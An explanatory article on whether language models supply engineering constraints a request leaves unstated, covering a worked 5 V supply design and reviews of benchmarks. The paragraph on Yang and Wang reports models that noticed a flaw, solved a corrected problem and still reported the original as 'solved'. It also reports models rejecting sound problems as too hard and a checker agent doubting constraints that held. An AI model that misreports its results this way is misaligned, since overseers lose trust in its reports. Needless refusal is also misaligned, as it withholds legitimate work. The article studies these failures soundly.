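# Do language models infer the engineering constraints that a problem statement leaves unstated?

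## What engineering problem statements leave out

An engineering problem statement describes something to design or a quantity to calculate. For a design, it specifies what the thing must do, how well, and sometimes with which parts. It almost never lists every condition that determines whether the result will work. Writers omit some conditions because any competent engineer would supply them, and others because they forgot or never knew about them. People now give such statements to large language models, which have to fill the same gaps.

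A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a request by making such predictions repeatedly. Claude, GPT and Gemini are families of these models. Their training text probably covers most of the ordinary facts of electronics. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It can open files, run a simulation or send someone a message, then read what comes back and choose its next step. The agents that Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested in *FDE-Gym* started with a copy of a simulated company's working software, its documents and a staff directory. An agent can find facts missing from the request, whereas a model without tools has only its training and the words of the request.

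A one-line request might ask for a supply that turns 12 volts into 5 volts at 1 ampere, with 10 µF of capacitance at the output. (A capacitor stores charge and steadies the voltage; the microfarad, µF, measures how much it stores.) An engineer would add requirements that the request doesn't state. The input capacitor must withstand more than 12 volts, since real inputs overshoot when someone plugs them in. The output capacitor must still provide 10 µF with 5 volts across it, and a ceramic capacitor marked 10 µF may provide much less. A linear regulator, which turns the surplus voltage into heat, would have to dissipate 7 watts, so the engineer will probably choose a switching regulator, which wastes much less power but has requirements of its own. The parts must also be available to buy. The engineer would also like to know whether the 12 volts comes from a bench supply or a car, how hot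 the box gets, and what the 5 volts will power, but can't infer these from the request.

Each of these is an unstated constraint, a condition that the design must meet but the problem statement does not mention. Quality standards have long treated such conditions as binding. The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory", as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Requirement*. A need is "generally implied" if the parties take it for granted by custom or common practice. (ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and revised some of its definitions.) BALI's *The Standard*, the trade standard for British landscapers, obliges a firm to work out requirements that the customer did not state but that the intended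 use makes necessary. Its example is a client who wants a path from A to B and is unlikely to know what sub-base would suit it. *EngiBench* (2025), a set of engineering problems for testing language models, likewise counts the recognition of implicit assumptions as part of engineering ability.

### The kinds of unstated constraint

Many unstated constraints come from how real parts behave. A part's nominal value, the one printed on it, holds under the maker's standard conditions. A ceramic capacitor loses capacitance when a steady voltage is applied, which is called DC bias loss. StarFish Medical's *MLCC dc bias effects* describes a 4.7 µF capacitor, rated for 25 volts, that provides only about 1.3 µF at 10 volts. Temperature and age also affect capacitance, as Lu notes in *Variability and Tolerance of Ceramic Capacitors*. The effective capacitance is what the part provides in the circuit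 after all these effects and the variation between new parts are accounted for.

Other unstated constraints come from convention. For a 12-volt line, engineers often choose a capacitor rated for 25 volts, although a 16-volt part would survive on paper. Using a part below its maximum rating is called derating, and the usual margin varies by company and trade. However, Analog Devices' *Temperature and Voltage Variation of Ceramic Capacitors* (2012) compares 4.7 µF parts and reports that, within one package size and ceramic type, a higher voltage rating often made no difference to the capacitance lost under DC bias. A language model can therefore derate correctly and still choose a part that provides too little capacitance in the circuit.

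The place where a product will be used adds constraints that the circuit diagram doesn't show. The capacitance of some ceramic capacitors varies from 30 percent above to 80 percent below its nominal value as the temperature changes, so Murata's *Capacitor Guide* recommends a more stable type for places such as car interiors and ski resorts.

Manufacturing and cost add conditions that may matter only after the design is finished. A factory may replace one vendor's capacitor with another's that has the same type code. The common code X7R, for example, means that capacitance varies by no more than 15 percent between −55 and +125 °C, but it doesn't limit how much capacitance changes with voltage. For this reason, the engineer writing for Analog Devices now names particular parts from particular vendors instead of specifying "an X7R", and he warns customers to check the data before they accept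 a substitute.

The remaining kind consists of facts specific to the case, which engineering knowledge cannot supply. In one *FDE-Gym* scenario, a drilling company's vice president asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, but the company is losing money through disputed monthly claims against a contractor for lost drilling time. To fix that, the agent has to find the contract rule that applies, confirm its meaning with a cost engineer and get a change approved. For the power supply, one such fact is the length of the cable to the load.

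### Apply it or ask

The most important distinction in practice is between inferable constraints, which a competent engineer can supply from general knowledge, and case-specific facts, which someone has to ask for, look up or measure. A model should apply an inferable constraint without being told, and preferably mention that it has done so. Asking the customer whether a capacitor must survive its own working voltage would waste time. If a case-specific fact is missing, such as the temperature inside the enclosure, the model can ask for it or state an assumption that the customer can correct. A model that silently assumes room temperature has made a decision that belonged to the customer.

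Some constraints can be only partly inferred. Any engineer can infer that high-capacitance ceramic capacitors lose capacitance under voltage, but Analog Devices' *How to Measure Capacity Versus Bias Voltage on MLCCs* notes that the amount differs considerably from one type to another. The engineer has to look up the size of the loss in the part's datasheet, the manufacturer's document of ratings and behaviour, or have it measured if the datasheet omits the curve of capacitance against voltage.

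*FDE-Gym* gives some idea of how much missing facts can lower performance. It scores a delivered system from 0 (no better than the customer's unchanged system) to 1 (as good as an expert's solution). The three leading models scored 0.73 to 0.82 when the instructions spelled out the rules and constraints, and 0.39 to 0.62 when the agents had to discover them. Contact with the customer's staff lowers the score, so part of the drop probably reflects that penalty rather than a failure to discover the constraints. Most of the tasks also involve business software, which is very different from circuit design.

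An underspecified request is also different from an ambiguous one. "10 µF at the output" is ambiguous because it could mean 10 µF printed on the part or 10 µF left in the circuit, and an engineer can finish a design on either reading. A request to choose a heatsink without giving the surrounding air temperature is underspecified, because no reading of it yields an answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) makes the distinction exact by representing a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known, and a target variable to solve for. The problem is underspecified if and only if the known values and the constraints do not determine the target. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. If *y* is the number of eggs left, *x*₀ the number at the start and *x*₁ the number eaten, then *y* = *x*₀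 − *x*₁ and *x*₁ = 1, but *y* cannot be determined because *x*₀ is unknown.

Other researchers use the word more loosely. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. By that definition, the power supply request is underspecified even if general knowledge could supply what is missing. Under the stricter definition, it stops being underspecified once the solver adds the relevant engineering rules to the list of constraints, provided that no case-specific fact is missing. Usually more than one such fact is missing, and that seems to be harder for models. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models recognised that information was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems that lacked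 two facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high.

### Four steps from a fact to a design

Even when an unstated constraint can be inferred, the designer has to know the relevant fact, see that it matters here, put a number on it, and change the design accordingly. A model can fail at any of these steps.

| Step | For the 10 µF output capacitor | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
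| Knowing the fact | Ceramic capacitors lose capacitance under a steady voltage | What is DC bias loss? |
| Seeing that it matters here | This capacitor is ceramic and has 5 volts across it | What might go wrong with this circuit? |
| Putting a number on it | The maker's curve for this part, read at 5 volts | How much capacitance is left? |
| Changing the design | A larger package, or a second capacitor | The original request, judged by the parts list that comes back |

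People fail at these steps as well. The engineer in the Analog Devices account had worked with capacitors for more than 25 years when a timing circuit in an LED lamp misbehaved. The resistors measured fine. So did the capacitor when he took it off the board, because a bench meter applies almost no steady voltage. He suspected heat, checked the datasheet to confirm his memory of the X7R limits, and learned that his 4.7 µF capacitor typically gave 1.5 µF at the 12 volts he was using. He had not known that capacitance falls under DC voltage. StarFish Medical describes engineers who know about this loss but assume that it is harmless below the rated voltage, or that the part's tolerance of plus or minus 10 percent already includes it.

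The repair took some design judgement. A capacitor in a larger package would have kept 3.4 µF or more, but space was limited. Instead, he raised the resistor values about fivefold, which let him use a 1.0 µF capacitor in the original package size. That capacitor kept about 85 percent of its capacitance.

A correct answer to "what is DC bias loss?" is weak evidence that a model would consider the effect unprompted. The question names the effect, so the model does not have to pick it out from everything else it knows about capacitors. It also does not have to decide whether the effect matters in a particular circuit, calculate anything, or change a design. A model could define the effect perfectly and still put a single 10 µF capacitor on the output because the request specified 10 µF.

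A language model can notice a flaw in a problem without acting on it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems, one version sound and the other made physically impossible by a single changed value or assumption. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem, and still reported the original as solved, so software that read only the status would have accepted all 11. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems, an older model, Sonnet 5, ran the check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. AI raters sorted these replies and no human validated the sorting, though numerical checks supported the 11 corrected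 answers. The flaws were also visible in the problem statements, and constraints that a statement never mentions should, if anything, be harder to notice.

Agents show a similar gap between having the facts and using them. On 23 tasks in Yang and colleagues' *FDE-Gym*, the best configuration obtained every key fact the customer's staff could provide, but its system achieved at least 80 percent of the expert solution's improvement on only 10 of them.

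The question of which unstated facts matter is older than language models. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone, such as the fact that painting a box does not move it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved that technical problem, but philosophers took up the wider question of how any reasoner can tell what is relevant without first examining everything irrelevant. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, connects the frame problem to a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash. A model got the puzzle right 30 percent of the time when given the facts and 85 percent of the time when made to state its goal first.

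### What "reliably" means

A model that supplies an unstated constraint once can miss it the next time, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The same request can therefore produce both sound and bad designs. Small failure rates also compound. If a design depends on ten unstated constraints and a model meets each of them 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Because of the randomness, comparisons between models also need repeated tests. Yang and Wang found two cases in which a newer version of a model rejected more impossible problems than an older version, but only one of the two gaps reappeared when they ran the test again.

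Models should also meet unstated requirements reliably when the wording changes. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three everyday tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, describing products), left some of them out of the prompts, and measured how often the output met them anyway. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an omitted requirement more than 98 percent of the time. For conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, the figure was 22.9 percent. Success also varied from prompt to prompt more than twice as much for omitted requirements as for stated ones. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all long superseded, so these rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform. The weakness on conditional requirements is more worrying for engineering, where nearly every constraint is conditional. For example, DC bias loss matters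 for some ceramic capacitors and hardly at all for others. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) shows how to test for sensitivity to wording by keeping the underlying problem fixed and changing the story around it, or by adding irrelevant and misleading sentences.

The last condition is that a model should not invent constraints. A model that attached every known caveat to every request would get full marks on a test that counts only missed constraints, but it would also specify aerospace parts for a desk lamp. In Yang and Wang's experiment, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the sound ones, each time on the ground that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Checking programs can also object to sound work. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) pairs one agent that writes equations for how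 a material responds to stretching with a second that checks them against physical laws. When given only minimal instructions about those laws, the checking agent raised doubts about constraints that the equations satisfied, including the basic requirement that stored elastic energy cannot be negative.

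## A 5-volt supply worked through with real components

You can usually calculate whether a caveat matters in a particular circuit. Suppose someone asks for a supply that turns 12 V into 5 V at 0.5 A, using a linear regulator that needs at least 10 µF at its output.

The textbook answer takes a few lines. An adjustable regulator compares a fraction of its output with a fixed reference voltage inside the chip and corrects the output until they match. Two resistors, the feedback divider, set that fraction:

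output voltage = reference voltage × (1 + R₁/R₂)

With a 0.8 V reference, resistors of 105 kΩ (R₁) and 20 kΩ (R₂) give 0.8 × 6.25 = 5.00 V. The designer picks a regulator that accepts 12 V and can deliver more than 0.5 A, then adds a 22 µF ceramic capacitor, more than twice what the regulator needs. The design is complete on paper, but in practice the regulator would overheat, the output could be off by more than 100 mV, and the capacitor would probably provide less than 10 µF.

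### The output capacitor

A ceramic capacitor is a stack of thin ceramic layers between metal plates. Coppens, Bershadsky and colleagues, in a white paper for the capacitor maker Vishay, give its capacitance as

C = n × ε₀ × K × A / t

where n is the number of layers, A the area over which the plates overlap, t the thickness of each layer and ε₀ a physical constant. K, the dielectric constant, measures how strongly the ceramic polarises in an electric field.

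Class II capacitors, such as X5R and X7R, get a very high K from barium titanate. Below roughly 125 °C, the titanium atom in each cell of this crystal sits off-centre, which makes the cell a tiny electric dipole. When the voltage across the capacitor changes slightly, many dipoles shift, and the capacitor takes in a lot of charge for its size. A steady voltage holds some of the dipoles in place so that they no longer follow small changes, which lowers K and therefore the capacitance. *High CV MLCC DC/AC Bias Ageing Capacitance Loss Explained* (Zednicek, 2019) reports that the loss grows with the voltage per millimetre of ceramic. Thinner layers therefore give more capacitance in a small package but also lose more of it.

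Class I capacitors use ceramics that have no permanent dipoles to hold in place. Murata (2019) leaves DC bias out of its simulation tool for these parts because their capacitance hardly changes. But they are larger for a given capacitance. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (Walker, Ochoa-Ricoux and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit board for a neutrino detector that has to run for 20 years. At 900 V, a class II capacitor marked 4.7 nF behaved like a 3.0 nF class I part. The team chose a 3.9 nF class I capacitor about 5.7 mm long. The 5-volt supply needs about 2,500 times as much capacitance, so class I is not a realistic choice here, even though much of the detector part's size comes from its 2,000 V rating.

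The 22 µF capacitor will therefore be class II. YAGEO's *C0805C226M8PACTU* is a typical one: X5R, rated for 10 V, in the 0805 package, which measures 2 by 1.25 mm. Its tolerance is 20 percent, and temperature can take away another 15 percent. If it also lost 55 percent to DC bias, the effective capacitance would be

22 µF × 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.85 = 6.7 µF

The factor of 0.45 is an assumption, and real parts vary widely. A Texas Instruments (2022) design uses four 47 µF capacitors that provide 110 µF at 5 V, or 59 percent of their combined nominal value. The Texas Instruments (2020) datasheet for the TPS563211 switching converter uses 22 µF capacitors that keep 66.8 percent, but its component values imply an output of 3.3 V at most. Zednicek's example, a 10 µF part rated for 6.3 V, keeps 40 percent at 5 V. Analog Devices' *800 mA Ultralow Noise, High PSRR, RF Linear Regulator*, the datasheet for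 the ADM7150, shows a 10 µF capacitor in the larger 1206 package that keeps 97 percent at 5 V.

| Capacitor that supplies the bias figure | Share kept | 22 µF after tolerance, bias and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 µF, 10 V, 1206 package, at 5 V | 97% | 14.5 µF |
| 22 µF, 16 V, 0805 package, at 3.3 V or less | 66.8% | 9.99 µF |
| 47 µF, 16 V, at 5 V | 59% | 8.8 µF |
| Assumed figure | 45% | 6.7 µF |
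| 10 µF, 6.3 V, 0805 package, at 5 V | 40% | 6.0 µF |

The break-even point is about 67 percent. A single 22 µF capacitor in a small package will probably fall short of 10 µF, since the best estimate from a real part at 5 V is 8.8 µF. One in a larger package might reach 10 µF, though it would lose more capacitance than the 10 µF part in the table if its layers were thinner. A designer who always adds a second capacitor will sometimes add one the circuit doesn't need.

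The verdict also depends on whether "at least 10 µF" means nominal or effective capacitance. Analog Devices recommends at least 10 µF for the ADM7150, but a footnote requires more than 7.0 µF over all operating conditions, so the 10 µF is nominal and an effective 8.8 µF would be enough. Texas Instruments (2015) gives 10 µF as the minimum effective capacitance for another chip, so 8.8 µF would fail there. Engineers can't always tell which is meant, and one asked on a Texas Instruments forum in a thread titled *do the suggested capacitor values consider the degrading due the dc bias*. Only the datasheet or the manufacturer can settle this. The calculations below use the stricter reading, 10 µF effective.

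Age lowers the figure further. YAGEO's capacitor loses 5 percent of its capacitance with each tenfold increase in time. If the nominal value applies 1,000 hours after the last heating, a common reference point, then two more such losses by 100,000 hours (about 11 years) reduce 8.8 µF to 7.9 µF. Steady voltage also causes a slow loss that the standard ageing figure leaves out. Coppens and colleagues kept 100 nF capacitors from four makers at 40 percent of their rated voltage for 1,000 hours. Parts from Vishay's three competitors lost more than 20 percent beyond the immediate bias loss, while Vishay's lost about 5 percent. These percentages may not apply here, because Vishay was testing its own product against its rivals' and the capacitances were far below 22 µF.

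Even the manufacturer's own curve can overstate capacitance. In *Introduction to Non-Invasive Current Estimation (NICE)* (Fasig, White and colleagues, 2018), a vendor's model predicted 91 µF for a 100 µF capacitor at 1.2 V, but ten real ones averaged 53.1 µF. The model had apparently assumed a 1 V test signal, whereas the ripple on a working supply is nearer 10 mV, and class II capacitance is lower for small signals. Zednicek compounds a 15 percent loss from this effect with losses from bias, temperature and age, and gets 2.9 µF for a part marked 10 µF. Murata's *Chip Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors for Consumer Electronics & Industrial Equipment*, a datasheet for another 22 µF part, plots bias loss measured with a 0.5 V test signal and includes a warning that its specifications are only typical.

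A common remedy is to use capacitors with a higher voltage rating. For one of its converters, Texas Instruments (2019) recommends a rating of at least twice the maximum output voltage, or using more capacitors. According to Analog Devices' ADM7150 datasheet, higher-rated parts are generally more stable, although the company's 2012 comparison often found no such benefit. The type code is no more reliable as a guide to capacitance loss. Nordic Semiconductor's *DC bias* lists two 1 µF capacitors of the same size. At 3 V, the X5R part, rated for 10 V, lost 20 percent of its capacitance, while the X7R part, rated for 6.3 V, lost 40 percent.

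The simplest repair is a second 22 µF capacitor beside the first, since capacitances in parallel add up. Two give 17.5 µF with the 59 percent figure and 13.5 µF with the assumed 45 percent. Brantingham and Grover (2025), in *Automating Capacitor Part Selection with Dual-Objective Optimization*, state the general condition:

N₁C₁ + N₂C₂ + … ≥ C_eff

Here C₁ is the derated capacitance of one type of part, N₁ is the number of those parts the designer uses, and C_eff is the effective capacitance the circuit requires. Brantingham and Grover derate for voltage. For a worst-case design, each derated capacitance should also account for tolerance, temperature and age.

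Many combinations satisfy the condition, and they differ in cost and board area. Brantingham and Grover's example uses hypothetical parts to meet a requirement of 4 µF at 3.3 V. Five 2.2 µF capacitors cost 1.5 cents and take up 3.5 mm², while one 2.2 µF and two 4.7 µF capacitors cost 1.7 cents and take up 3.3 mm². Either set provides 4.25 µF from 11 µF or more of nominal capacitance. Adding output capacitance can also mean increasing other capacitors. For the ADM7150, Analog Devices advises designers who exceed 10 µF at the output to increase two others to match.

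### Resistor and reference tolerance

The textbook answer gives exactly 5.00 V because it uses nominal values. Suppose the reference and both resistors have tolerances of 1 percent. An error in the reference moves the output by the same percentage. A resistor error affects only the part of the output that R₁ contributes, 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 V, which is 84 percent of the total. The output is highest when R₁ is 1 percent high and R₂ is 1 percent low, because their ratio is then about 2 percent high. With the reference also 1 percent high, the worst-case error is

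0.84 × 2% + 1% = 2.68%, or 134 mV

All three parts will rarely sit at their limits in the unfavourable direction at once. The root-sum-square method allows for this by squaring the separate contributions, adding them and taking the square root:

√(1² + 0.84² + 0.84²) = 1.55%, or 78 mV

This method suits large production runs in which the errors are independent and centred on the nominal value, and the maker can accept a few bad units or remove them by testing. If each 1 percent limit marks three standard deviations of a bell-shaped spread, about 27 supplies in 10,000 will be off by more than 78 mV. If the part values are spread evenly between their limits, about 1 in 12 will be. Worst-case analysis is right when every unit has to comply, or when nobody knows how the part values are distributed. DC bias loss doesn't belong in a root-sum-square calculation, because it lowers every capacitor's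 value instead of scattering the values around nominal.

Whether 134 mV matters depends on the load, which the request doesn't describe. The design passes by both methods if the load accepts 5 percent either way (250 mV), but if the limit is 2 percent (100 mV), it passes by root-sum-square and fails in the worst case.

Resistors with a 0.1 percent tolerance cost more but reduce the worst-case error to 1.17 percent, or 58 mV, nearly all of which comes from the reference. A higher reference voltage also helps. The adjustable version of the ADM7150 multiplies 1.5 V instead of 0.8 V, according to Analog Devices, so resistor errors affect only 70 percent of the output. The designer could also buy the fixed 5 V version, which needs no external divider and stays within 2 percent over its full range of input voltage, load and temperature, but nobody can adjust its output later.

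### Heat

At 0.5 A, the linear regulator would have to dissipate

(12 − 5) V × 0.5 A = 3.5 W

The load receives 2.5 W, so the regulator wastes more power than it delivers. Thermal resistance is the rise in the chip's temperature for each watt it dissipates. At 50 °C per watt, a plausible figure for a small package on a circuit board, the rise is 3.5 W × 50 °C/W = 175 °C. In a room at 25 °C, the chip would reach 200 °C.

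The ADM7150 looks suitable, since it accepts up to 16 V and delivers up to 800 mA, but its chip must stay below 150 °C. Copper on the board spreads the heat. In the smaller of the regulator's two packages, thermal resistance falls from 165 °C per watt with 25 mm² of copper to 68 with 500 mm² and 42 with 6,400 mm², a square 8 cm on a side. Even with that much copper, the chip would reach about 172 °C in a 25 °C room. To stay within the limit there, the designer would have to reduce the current to about 0.42 A, roughly half the rated maximum. The request doesn't give the surrounding temperature, but the designer hardly needs it, because without that reduction this layout would work only in air below about 3 °C.

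If someone built the supply anyway, it would probably not burn out, but its 5 V output would keep switching off and on, because the ADM7150 turns itself off at about 155 °C and on again below 140 °C. A quick test at low current would not reveal the problem.

More copper can't make the design work, and a larger package with a heatsink takes up space and still wastes 3.5 W. If the input could be 6.2 V, as in Analog Devices' example circuit, the heat would fall to 0.6 W, but the request specifies 12 V. A switching converter with an assumed efficiency of 90 percent would lose only about 0.3 W, but it adds an inductor, electrical noise and a more demanding board layout. If the load needs a very quiet supply, a switching converter can produce 6.2 V and a linear regulator can bring that down to 5 V, though the design then needs both circuits.

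For a 5 V output from the TPS563211 in the new design, Texas Instruments recommends a 4.7 µH inductor and two 22 µF capacitors, with the inductance times the effective capacitance between 50 and 200 µH × µF. With that inductor, the effective capacitance should be between 10.6 and 42.6 µF. One 22 µF capacitor provides only 8.8 µF, but two provide a total of 17.5 µF, which is within the range. Four could exceed the upper limit, because they would provide about 51 µF if bias were the only loss.

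Bias loss is worse at the input, where the capacitor has 12 V across it. Texas Instruments (2021) chose a 22 µF capacitor rated for 25 V for the input of a similar converter, and it kept 18 percent of its capacitance, or 4 µF. The linear design had the same problem, since the ADM7150 needs more than 7.0 µF at its input as well. After allowing for tolerance and temperature, it would need three of these capacitors.

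### Engineers miss it too

Practising engineers don't reliably make these corrections either. StarFish Medical calls DC bias loss "poorly understood by even experienced engineers", and Analog Devices says designers often don't understand it well. Lu, writing for a capacitor maker, lists it among the "often overlooked peculiarities" of these parts. Nordic Semiconductor, however, considers it "quite well-known". Both views can be right, since engineers can know about the effect and still not allow for it. Allowing for it can be very simple. Texas Instruments (2018) calculates that one converter needs more than 7 µF at its output, then specifies 22 µF because capacitance falls under DC bias.

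Mistakes also get past companies that test their parts. Zednicek describes a manufacturer that had approved a 10 µF capacitor from two vendors. During a shortage it added a third vendor's version to keep the production line running, and systems failed because the new part lost more capacitance. None of these accounts measures how often engineers overlook the effect, and companies that publish tutorials have some incentive to think people need them. But the accounts are consistent enough that a model that occasionally misses DC bias loss may do no worse than many of the engineers it assists.

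## Engineering questions marked by experts

One way to test whether a model makes corrections like these is to ask it engineering questions and have someone with engineering experience mark the answers. The two most relevant question sets date from 2025, and newer models have superseded all those tested. The results provide little evidence about current systems, but they show what this kind of marking can and can't measure.

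### Twenty questions about design intentions

For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (2025), Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues wrote 20 product design questions with implicit goals and constraints. Some asked what a system was for, whether it suited a given use, or why it was structured as it was. Others asked about trade-offs involving unstated limits on cost, energy, material or feasibility. The rest contained something absurd, such as an overpowered motor, and tested whether the model would object. The last two kinds come closest to testing whether models infer unstated constraints, since a question with an overpowered motor, for example, doesn't state that a motor can be too powerful.

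The team tested GPT-4o and three models run on its own computers. An answer scored 0 if it was wrong or nonsensical, 0.5 if it was partly correct and at the level of a junior engineer, and 1 if it matched a senior engineer's analysis. The team asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer.

| Category | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
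| Purpose of the product | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Fit to a use | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Reasons for a design choice | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Implicit trade-offs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Rejecting absurd designs | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The models often used generic reasoning about trade-offs and overlooked diminishing returns. Most of them accepted absurd designs that would work technically but made no sense in context. Heesch and colleagues also noticed, across their wider set of more than 100 questions, that models avoided a plain "no" and tended to stretch the use case instead, which led them to wrong answers.

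These scores rest on very few questions. Each category appears to have about four, since there are twenty questions in five categories and every score is a multiple of one eighth, as four questions graded in half marks would produce. Changing one answer from 0 to 1 therefore moves a category score by 0.25. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o on absurd designs amounts to a single question. Pooling the four models gives a firmer comparison, with 6 marks out of 16 for absurd designs and 10.5 out of 16 for fit to a use, but one badly worded question could still have lowered all four models' scores.

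An average of 0.5 is also hard to interpret. It could come from four answers at the level of a junior engineer, or from two excellent answers and two useless ones. The second set would be much more dangerous to rely on.

Counting only the worst answer to each question makes the marking strict. A model that earns full marks 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of doing so three times in a row, and a 33 percent chance of doing so five times in a row. A score of 0.25 doesn't mean three quarters of the answers were bad. The rule suits engineering, where one bad answer can end up in a product, but the scores depend on how many times the team repeated each question. No engineers answered the same questions, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

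### EngiBench

*EngiBench* is much larger, with 1,760 problems at three levels. Level 1 problems, such as calculating the energy a drone uses in 30 minutes at 200 watts, need one formula. Level 2 problems need several steps but still have one right answer. The 43 Level 3 problems are open-ended and come from mathematical modelling competitions.

Each problem at the first two levels also comes in three rewritten versions. One changes the wording or the numbers. Another adds the formulas, constants and assumptions that the solver needs. The third removes the engineering and leaves only the mathematics. The averages for the 16 models tested were:

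| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Reworded or renumbered | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge supplied | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

At Level 2, supplying the knowledge raised accuracy by only 2 points over the original, or 7 over the reworded version. Restating the problems as mathematics helped far more. The paper concludes that the models' main difficulty was translating a description into equations, which seems broadly right. However, the mathematical version also removes the need for some engineering knowledge, because it replaces any fact the solver would have to know with the number that follows from it. In the capacitor example, the model would be given 8.8 µF and would only have to compare it with 10.

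These two levels provide little evidence about unstated constraints, because their answer keys are based on textbook conditions. An assumption stated in the version with added knowledge may even remove a real-world complication. The instructions for writing these versions give "assume no heat loss" as an example.

Level 3 is more relevant. Its rubrics come from the competitions' official scoring standards and award up to 10 points for each of four abilities: extracting information, applying engineering knowledge, weighing competing objectives and handling uncertainty. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, and people with engineering backgrounds then reviewed and corrected the marks. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 7.1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 6.7 and Mixtral 3.2. The models were weakest at applying engineering knowledge and handling uncertainty.

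People averaged 8.7, but their answers to the original problems were award-winning competition entries, and the rubrics derive from the standards that judges use to pick winners. An ordinary engineer would probably have outscored GPT-4.1 by less than 1.6 points, if at all.

Three answers show how the experts awarded points for handling uncertainty. One problem was to plan the use of pens on a sheep farm, where conception rates, pregnancies and litter sizes vary. An answer that simulated 1,000 random scenarios and compared policies across them got 9.2 out of 10. In another problem, eight people tilt a drum by pulling on ropes. The answer mentioned that people differ in strength and reaction time but didn't calculate the effect, and got 2. In the third, messages from some weather stations got through 80 percent of the time, and the task required a 97 percent chance of success overall. The answer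 never calculated that chance and got 0.

In the sheep and weather problems, the uncertainty is part of the task, so a high mark shows that a model can calculate with uncertainty it has been told about. It is weaker evidence that the model would consider an effect like DC bias loss, which is not in the request for a power supply.

### What a marker sees that an answer key misses

*EngiBench*'s own example of a Level 2 problem shows the limits of an answer key. A drone flies 6 km at 30 km/h, and the question is whether its battery, rated at 8,000 mAh and 11.1 volts, can support the trip. On the flat half it uses 180 watts, and on the uphill half 20 percent more:

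216 W × 0.1 h + 180 W × 0.1 h = 39.6 Wh

The battery holds 88.8 Wh, so the answer is yes. A careful engineer would keep some charge in reserve for bad weather and an ageing battery, but a 20 percent reserve still leaves 71 Wh, which is enough. A model that considered the reserve therefore gets the same mark under the key as one that didn't, and only someone who reads the reasoning can tell which did. Similarly, a model might specify two 22 µF capacitors because it calculated the bias loss or because it always doubles the number of capacitors. The calculation would also work at the 12 V input, where the loss is much greater.

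A marker can also credit a caveat that the final answer leaves out. One of Yang and Wang's impossible problems describes a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull. The mechanics imply that the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the problem a gauge shows it moving down. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, set the gauge reading aside and solved the rest. Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed in contact. Both models reported the problem as solved, but an engineer reading the two replies would trust only the one that pointed out the contradiction.

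Some newer question sets give marks for this kind of reading. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), which covers heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, bases its rubric on how a senior engineer checks a junior colleague's calculation. One of its eight marks is for stating and justifying key assumptions because, according to the paper, unstated assumptions are the main source of errors that go unnoticed when engineers work together. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) also splits each solution into eight stages, and a language model marks each stage separately.

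### Where expert marking goes wrong

Rubrics can reward a model for listing caveats it doesn't act on. The drum answer earned 2 of the 4 points for error analysis just for acknowledging that people differ. A similar observation helped it earn 5 of 6 points for information extraction, even though its program scaled each person's strength arbitrarily. A model that ended every answer with "parts vary, and capacitance may fall under voltage" could earn similar points without changing any components.

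Automatic marks agree less with experts' marks when the criteria are vague. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on reports that models wrote for 97 problems from a Chinese postgraduate modelling competition. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, a generic rubric with headings such as "modelling rigour" scored 0.012, and criteria written for each problem scored 0.673. Some of the higher agreement arose because the experts, three medal-winning mathematics students, used the same problem-specific criteria. But the generic rubric was also flawed, since it gave most reports between 6.5 and 8.5 out of 10, including some with clear faults. When models lost marks for their assumptions, the most common reason was that they had stated an assumption without checking it.

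Markers usually know what each question is meant to test. A marker who knows that a question contains an absurd design will look for an objection and may find one in a vague answer. Heesch and colleagues describe neither blind marking nor a second marker. In ordinary work nobody tells the reviewer which constraint to look for, and a reviewer who has never heard of DC bias loss won't notice that the model's answer omits it. Marks from a test therefore don't show how many mistakes a reviewer would catch in practice.

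Using a language model as the marker saves time but adds a bias. *TPS-CalcBench* found that these markers tend to reward well-organised answers whether or not the content is correct.

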